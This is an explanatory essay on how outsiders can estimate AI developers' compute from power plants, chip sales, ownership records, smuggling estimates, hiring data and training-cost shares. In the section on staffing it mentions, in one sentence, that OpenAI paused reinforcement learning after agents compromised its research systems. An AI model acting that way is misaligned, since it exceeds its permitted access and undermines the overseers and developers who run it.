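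But a power plant is also hard to hide. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines at Southaven in satellite images from mid-May, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. Dividing by a PUE of 1.4 gives about 930 megawatts of IT power, very close to Epoch AI's figure for June. If some of the turbines are spares, the true figure is lower, so such a count is best treated as an upper limit.

The paperwork was less helpful. In April 2026 the groups suing xAI believed there were 33 turbines on the site, and Mississippi's environmental regulator then put the number at 46. The regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, so the permit it issued in March covered 41 permanent generators that xAI had not yet installed and none of the turbines it was using. The permitted generators total about 1.2 gigawatts, so an estimate based on the permit would have been nearly right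 even though it counted different machines.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each site's energy consumption, installed IT power and other figures every year. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May for the previous calendar year. Because operators report a site's total consumption, the figures can include power that never passes through the public grid.

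For nowcasting, however, the European data are too late and too coarse. A site does not have to report the electricity it uses in January until May of the next year, more than 15 months later. The regulation keeps figures for individual data centers confidential, so the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. The reports also do not separate AI from other computing. The rule does not apply to any of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database, because four are in the United States and the fifth is in Malaysia.

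## What do chip sales and ownership records reveal?

A developer can put a data center almost anywhere but must get the chips from one of a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI chip to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

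Most of these companies publish quarterly accounts for their shareholders. Outsiders can use these accounts to estimate the world's stock of AI chips without locating data centers, so the estimate can include the roughly half of chips missing from Epoch AI's database of sites.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI hardware each quarter but not the number of chips. Epoch AI works the number out for each model of chip:

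chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

"Compute revenue" is Nvidia's term for sales of chips and servers, excluding networking equipment. Estimates of each chip type's share of this revenue come mostly from what executives say when they present the results, and prices come from news reports and analysts. For example, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips in the quarter ending in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each chip brought in $33,000 to $42,000, which gives 262,000 to 333,000 chips. Each is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, so the total is 660,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents.

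Estimates of chip sales based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price per chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that outside China the company had sold 4 million chips of its previous generation, Hopper, for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI estimates from the accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. Epoch AI uses somewhat higher prices and arrives at 4.3 million.

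This estimate is close to Huang's 4 million partly because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions in light of Nvidia's figure. Its *Changelog* for the sales data describes a bug that had made the model use higher prices than the researchers intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions and ended up almost where they had started.

The count of Blackwell chips is a better test, because Epoch AI left the discrepancy alone. Its model gives 2.54 million up to October 2025, about 15% below Nvidia's figure of 3 million. (Huang actually said 6 million, because he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.)

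The other designers publish less, and the estimates for them have changed more. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from what Broadcom tells investors. It then divides that by an estimated price per chip, based on the cost of making a TPU plus Broadcom's profit margin, to get the number of TPUs. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to newer TPUs. This raised its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their total compute by 36%.

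The researchers first estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at roughly 2.5 million, based on the data centers they knew about. They cut the estimate to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes.

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. These intervals are wider than is typical for GDP estimates, but narrower than those for single training runs.

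Analysts can also start at the factory. Epoch AI used TSMC's revenue to estimate how many wafers the company processed with its 3-nanometer technology. Over four quarters, its estimates were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis. This supports the step from revenue to wafers, though such wafers are also used to make phone chips.

### From sale to operation

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of them were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the working stock by looking at how many chips had been sold some months earlier:

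| Assumed delay | Running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100-equivalents |
| One quarter | 16 million |
| Two quarters | 12 million |

The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, so a three-month delay lowers the working total by 20%. If the stock grew by 10% a year, the same delay would lower the total by about 2%. A delay of that length would hardly matter for most kinds of equipment.

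Nobody outside the industry knows the average delay between the sale of a chip and its installation in a data center. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server builder, which still has to build the servers and get them to a data center. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late that year it was down to weeks. Epoch AI finds the shorter time plausible because the chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 or more each, and CoreWeave was adding so many that storing a quarter's supply would have tied up billions of dollars. In its estimates for individual developers, Epoch AI allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.

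The delay between selling chips and putting them to use helps nowcasters. Nvidia publishes its results a few weeks after each quarter ends, when many of the chips it sold are not yet running. Sales are therefore one of the few signals that can be available before the activity they help estimate.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone had the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

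The figures for the end of 2025 imply that about 4 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last quarter of that year. If sales then grew at the usual rate, the next three quarters added about 5, 6.3 and 8 million, bringing the cumulative total to roughly 39 million by the end of September 2026. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 31 million of those would have been running by then. These estimates are extrapolated from round numbers and could easily be off by several million. Like Epoch AI's sales total, they also ignore retired chips, though most of the chips are too new for that to matter much.

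### From chips to owners

Nvidia doesn't publish a customer list, but it has repeatedly said that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft at around 21% of data center revenue and Meta at 11%.

Epoch AI then compares the results with what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen that year, even though Meta was rushing to build AI data centers. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

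The method is rough, but it gives a fairly clear picture of who owns most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

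Estimates become much better when a company discloses more, as CoreWeave does. It added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, which is within about 1% of the 1,453 watts Epoch AI had calculated for an installed H100 from the server's specifications. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's working fleet at 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of only 758,000 to 805,000. At typical rental prices, a fleet that size would have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

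### The chips left over

If the world total and the owners' shares were both exact, anyone could look for hidden compute by subtraction:

chips made − chips traced = chips unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten did this in mid-2026 with Epoch AI's figures. They call the units chips, but the figures appear to be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

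Most of the 3.36 million is probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Tesla, for example, has said it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million, and they treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

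A limit of one million H100-equivalents is generous, since the cluster behind Grok 4 was about a tenth of that size. It isn't firm, though, because it depends on Epoch AI's estimate of the world total being right. If chipmakers had sold 10% more than Epoch AI estimates, there would be another 2 million H100-equivalents that the subtraction leaves out.

The difficulty is that a small error in a large total can be bigger than the thing one is looking for. Suppose that the standard error is 3% for both the number made and the number traced, and that the two errors are independent. These are optimistic assumptions. The errors are then about 610,000 and 470,000, and the error in the difference is:

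√(610,000² + 470,000²) ≈ 770,000

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would raise the remainder from 4.5 million to 4.6 million. That change is about an eighth of one standard error, which is too small to notice. Both totals would have to be accurate to about 0.2% for the cluster to stand out by two standard errors.

Real accounts are much less precise. Nvidia describes its largest customers' share in phrases such as "approximately 50%", and it had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One percentage point of that total is more than 130,000 H100-equivalents, which is larger than the whole hidden cluster.

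Simple mistakes can cause even larger errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data reports that until April 2026 the researchers had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" category. This inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for after tracing.

Subtraction works better on a single customer. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips were only half as many as in the hypothetical cluster above, but they made up 37% of Megaspeed's purchases, which is too much to be a rounding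 error.

Even so, a gap like this does not show where the chips went. Nvidia later said, without giving a number, that it had found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

### Smuggling to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips smuggled into China are still included in the world total, because Nvidia sold them to someone. But the sales records are wrong about where those chips ended up and who has them.

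Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, and equal to about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the ownership data's "other" category, which probably includes most of the smuggled chips.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled, the researchers added up the shipments alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

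The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. Without any discount for false allegations, 282,000 would become 2.8 million at a 10% detection rate and 350,000 at 80%. The final estimate from this side was about 530,000.

The second approach was to estimate the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both numbers are very uncertain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 38 to 150 sellers and from about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. This gave a central estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

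Epoch AI averaged simulated results from the two estimates, which also narrowed the interval. The narrower interval is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, but some of the same cases appear in both.

Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but overlap with it. One is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the other is from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

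| Estimate | Years covered | Central figure, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for its black-market estimate. Some of the underlying evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

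Customs records are a more independent source of evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way. The comparison would miss any goods that smugglers mislabeled at both ends.

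### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without importing them. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald also estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

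Rented compute is even harder to measure than smuggled compute. A rough calculation in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a 13-fold range that leaves the true amount close to unknown. The upper figure seems to be a limit on what could be available to rent after American developers have taken their share, so it isn't evidence that Chinese companies rent anywhere near that much.

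The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* that under US rules tightened on November 19, 2026, exporters need licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rules also restrict overseas data centers from supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing remotely. License applications could give the US government its first systematic record of who rents what, but outsiders would probably not see them. Companies that want to avoid the rules also have an incentive to hide their customers or owners.

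A chip owner's address is a poor guide to who controls or uses the chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November that both companies have Chinese owners. In China, according to financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the documents are accurate, a list of likely AI companies would not have led an analyst to those chips.

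### From owners to users

Epoch AI's ownership data assign rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear. Epoch AI needs other evidence to estimate how many chips a developer uses, and the quality of that evidence varies a great deal.

For OpenAI, an estimate based on reported spending closely matches one based on its disclosed power capacity. For Anthropic, the main figure for the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors, so Epoch AI widens its error range to allow for bias.

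Google DeepMind's compute takes several steps. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100-equivalents

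The sales records determine only the first number with any confidence. The 35% could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the 57% anywhere from 40% to 80%. Meta's split between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements is just as uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 33% to 80%, which it calls "vibe-sy".

Part of the uncertainty is about which chips count as OpenAI's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. But OpenAI probably had no control over them, so it could not have used them to train its next model.

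A cloud provider's public accounts sometimes reveal a limit on how much computing one customer is using. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's two largest customers provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that those two were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta had signed a contract worth about $2.3 billion a year, but it must have paid no more than $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year, so most of its chips had not yet arrived. This method works only when the provider is a public company with a few very large customers.

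A lease can also quickly move a large amount of compute from one developer to another. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The chips kept the same location and owner, and a satellite image would have shown the same cooling equipment before and after.

Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had 615,000 H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 1.19 million. By those estimates, the lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic alone removed almost half of SpaceXAI's compute and increased Anthropic's by a quarter. Outsiders could update their estimates because the deal became public. If the companies had kept it secret, an analyst with perfect records of every chip sale would still have attributed Colossus 1's compute to SpaceXAI.

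## What do hiring and staff movements reveal?

Chip sales and satellite images can miss a change in who is using a data center, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1. Job advertisements and staff records usually include the employer's name, so they might show who is working on what. Economists have long used similar records to estimate employment before the official figures come out.

### Postings and payrolls in economics

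The official US unemployment rate covers one week of each month and comes out three to four weeks later. *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecast that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes twice before each official figure. It combines 13 series, including online job postings, Google searches about unemployment, claims for unemployment benefits and other economists' forecasts.

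From these series the model estimates the share of workers who leave work each month and the share of unemployed people who stop being unemployed, either because they find a job or because they give up looking. Together, the two rates imply a level at which unemployment would settle:

settled unemployment rate = rate of leaving work ÷ (rate of leaving work + rate of leaving unemployment)

If 1% of workers became unemployed each month and 24% of the unemployed left unemployment, the unemployment rate would settle at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.24) = 4%. The model uses changes in this figure to predict changes in the official rate.

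Brave and colleagues reconstructed what the model would have forecast from January 2018 to March 2026, leaving out the months of the government shutdown. They also tried removing some of the inputs.

| Forecast of the unemployment rate | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.14 |
| Model without other economists' forecasts | 0.18 |
| Other economists' forecasts alone | 0.23 |
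| Model without those forecasts, benefit claims or the official survey of hiring and layoffs | 0.27 |
| Assuming no change from last month | 0.30 |

The 0.27 result is the most relevant to AI because that version of the model had to rely mainly on job postings, searches and opinion surveys. This version did only slightly better than assuming that nothing had changed. Even the full model gained most of its advantage during the pandemic, when unemployment was changing very fast.

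Payroll records are a stronger signal. The company ADP processes pay for about 26 million American workers, a fifth of private jobs. *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources* (Cajner, Crane and colleagues, 2022) combined ADP's records with the official monthly survey, and the best estimate gave the two about equal weight.

Cajner and colleagues measured growth in the raw ADP records only at firms that appeared two weeks in a row, since a new ADP client would otherwise look like a burst of hiring. They also reweighted the firms to match the economy's mix of firm sizes and industries, which markedly changed the long-run trend. Once a year they adjusted the results to match a near-census of jobs, which takes about two quarters to appear.

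More coverage doesn't remove the need for such corrections. Decker (2025), in *Comments on the payroll data*, estimates that the largest payroll firms could together cover at least a third of US jobs, but warns that the accuracy of the totals would still depend on the adjustments for bias. New businesses are especially hard to count because tracking existing ones doesn't reveal them. The official model's forecasts of the net jobs from businesses opening and closing are typically off by about 315,000 a year. Decker suggests looking for new businesses through their customers or suppliers. A secret AI project poses the same problem, since it won't be on anyone's list of employers to watch.

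### Five sources of data on AI hiring

A job advertisement can appear months before the work it describes. In September 2023 Microsoft advertised for a manager to lead its plans to power data centers with small nuclear reactors. A year later it agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner planned to restart. The advertisement was a good early sign of Microsoft's interest in nuclear power, but the deal was for an old full-size reactor, and readers could not have worked out the reactor's capacity from the advertisement.

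An advertisement for technicians in a small town can also point to a new data center, though a contractor may have placed it under another name. Counting advertisements is less reliable, because a single advertisement may cover twenty openings or none, and companies often approach senior researchers without advertising.

**Professional profiles** on sites such as LinkedIn are better for spotting a new team. If a dozen chip designers join the same software company, the company is probably designing a chip. But people may take months to update their profiles, and those on a secret project can leave it out. A count of profiles also rises when existing staff join the site, a similar problem to the one Cajner and colleagues found in ADP's records. Following only people who already had profiles would help.

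Staff movements can make a company's change of direction obvious. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new "superintelligence" laboratory. Outsiders could tell within weeks that Meta was rebuilding its AI effort, but they could not tell from the names of the new staff how large a model the group would train or when it would start.

**Visa filings** are more formal. To hire someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, an American employer must file an application giving the job title, wage and place of work. It can do so up to six months before the job starts, and the Department of Labor publishes the filings every quarter. Several filings for an unfamiliar address could reveal a new office. However, they cover only some foreign workers in one country, and an existing employee's move to another city can require a new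 filing. The number of filings can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the $100,000 fee the US government imposed on many new H-1B petitions in September 2025.

**Staff counts** are easier to compare with compute, and Epoch AI records both in its database of AI companies. But compute per employee is far from constant. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023, and its compute then grew about 17-fold in two years. If compute per employee had stayed the same, OpenAI would have had about 13,000 employees at the end of 2025, far more than it actually had.

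**Construction hiring** gives the most warning, often a year or more before a data center opens. A big site can need thousands of workers, many of them electricians. Local job advertisements may appear before the building is recognizable from above, though satellite images show more than hiring data once the walls are up. The near-census of jobs also gives construction employment by county, but it arrives too late to be much use for nowcasting, and the government withholds figures that could identify a single employer.

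An analyst who wanted to use any of these signals to estimate compute would need to run a test like the Chicago Fed's. The analyst would predict a developer's compute or its next release from the hiring data available on each past date, then compare the errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The data for such a test are limited. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover only five leading developers, and the predictions would be checked against estimates with wide ranges rather than known figures. There is also no established rate for converting hiring into FLOP.

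### The missing fission papers

The best-known inference from scientists' behavior was based on missing publications. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through recent Western journals in a university library in Voronezh. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing about fission, because the leading nuclear physicists in America and Britain had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

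He was right. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940, and the United States was greatly expanding its bomb program in 1942. But the missing papers could not show how big the program was or how far it had got. The Soviet government already had reports from its spies in Britain, so it is hard to say how much his letter mattered.

The silence was striking because physicists had recently published so much about fission. A review by the physicist Louis Turner, published in January 1940, covered nearly 100 papers from the first year after the discovery. However, many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar, which could also have explained the silence.

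How much silence should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would be in each case:

new odds = old odds × (chance of silence with a secret project ÷ chance of silence without one)

Suppose Flyorov first thought a secret project was 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4. If silence had a 90% chance with a project and a 10% chance without one, it was nine times as likely with a project. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%.

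Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI developer is hiding an unusually large training run, and the developer has not disclosed its training compute. The chance of it not disclosing this figure might be 95% if there is such a run, but it might also be 80% if there isn't, because companies keep the figure from their competitors anyway. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, which raises the probability of a hidden run from 20% to 23%.

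These numbers are illustrative, but the second case is closer to the situation today. Silence is still informative when a company used to disclose regularly. If it had published its training compute with every model and then stopped, outsiders would have reason to ask why, although a new competitor or a cautious lawyer could be just as good an explanation as a secret training run.

### Few people, many chips

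A training run can use twice as many chips, or last twice as long, without needing twice as many engineers, because much the same software runs on every chip. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and not all of them worked on training. Most employees of a large AI company do work other than training, such as sales or customer support, so its headcount may follow revenue more closely than training.

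Training can also stop without any change in staff. In July 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a sharp fall in the compute used for this kind of training, but a count of the company's researchers would have shown nothing unusual.

Proposals for AI treaties make little use of employment data. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance and only two, both with Aaron Scher as an author, include monitoring where researchers work. In one of these, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expect more from whistleblowers and interviews than from such monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer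 traces, which would make a small hidden project harder to find.

AI agents are making headcount an even worse signal. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

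Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks checking on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. If agents can do most of the routine monitoring, a developer may need even fewer people to keep a large run going.

Staff counts don't measure how much AI each researcher uses, which has grown quickly at OpenAI. The median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI over 250 working days, though running the agents may cost OpenAI less than its list prices. The median had been just over $600 a day in mid-August, so it doubled about twice in two months, in line with the trend Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every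 month*. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

To count agents as additional staff, an analyst would need to know how much human work an hour of agent time replaces. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday in mid-August and averaged 5.7 per researcher in October. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, the work done per researcher, including the researcher's own, would have risen from 4.1 to 6.7 workdays, an increase of more than 60% without any hiring.

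It is probably worth much less than that. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. That implies six people with agents are worth about ten without them, or roughly 1.7 each. The survey question was hypothetical, and running time measures how busy agents are but not how useful. The gap between 1.7 and 6.7 therefore gives a fair idea of how poorly headcount now measures the amount of research going on.

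Other developers may have a different ratio. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate counts tasks that Claude mostly completed from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings itself. The figure can't be converted into OpenAI's measure, so an analyst can't apply one company's adjustment to another.

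The movements of a few senior researchers may remain informative for longer than total headcount, because OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. But agents are starting to contribute ideas too. When OpenAI staff examined ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

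## Can outsiders tell training from everything else the chips do?

Chip sales, satellite images and staff records can together give a fair idea of how much compute a developer has, but they don't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers combine research and inference, and final training runs use a small part of the research compute.

### The share that goes to final runs

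The best-known estimate of that share is for OpenAI in 2024. According to investor documents that journalists saw, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion that year on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also counted $1 billion for research compute, which was that year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research compute $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, the total would be $7 billion.

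Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about its hardware than about its FLOP, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, give:

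63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value. If the three errors are independent, the 80% range for the cost is roughly $200 million to $750 million. Including the other models, Epoch AI estimated that all the final runs cost about $500 million, which is 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute and about 7% of its compute spending once inference is included.

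Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could start from each model's training compute in FLOP and convert it to dollars:

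cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that both companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections, and ran it at 15% to 35% utilization in pretraining. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, for example, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million. Because companies pay for a model's compute some months before they release it, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

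| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. That is a lower bound, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing them. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only the compute it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

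These are also shares of spending, and final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers debug code or wait for the next job. If experiments ran at half the utilization of final runs, then 10% of the spending, used on final runs, would buy about 18% of the FLOP.

Three companies are too few to show whether developers that follow the leaders use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs. They might, because they can copy what worked for the leaders and run fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. For a nowcaster who knows a developer's R&D compute, 10% to 23% is still a useful starting range for the share used in final runs.

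The split between R&D and inference shifts too. On the figures above, R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, compared with roughly half of its compute in 2025. At Anthropic, R&D's share seems to have risen. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D took about 60%. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

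Filings like this are the best evidence available, but they go out of date quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than its compute bill for the previous two quarters combined. The company could have divided the new capacity between training and other uses quite differently.

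### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Anyone who inferred the size of OpenAI's training runs from its total compute in 2025 would have got the direction of change wrong. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Yet OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and its total capacity was growing even faster.

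Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. New reinforcement learning methods then made later training much more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and keeping later training at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies by task.

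OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it didn't have time to run all the experiments and prepare all the training data this would have required. Competitors were gaining on it, so it released a smaller model. It used the extra R&D compute largely for experiments.

Nobody outside OpenAI has exact figures for the GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 training runs, and Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 vary. The $200 million in its illustration is at the bottom of the range that its hardware assumptions imply, while a footnote to the same article suggests a cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. The comparison with GPT-5 is more reliable than either estimate because it requires only that one run was bigger than the other.
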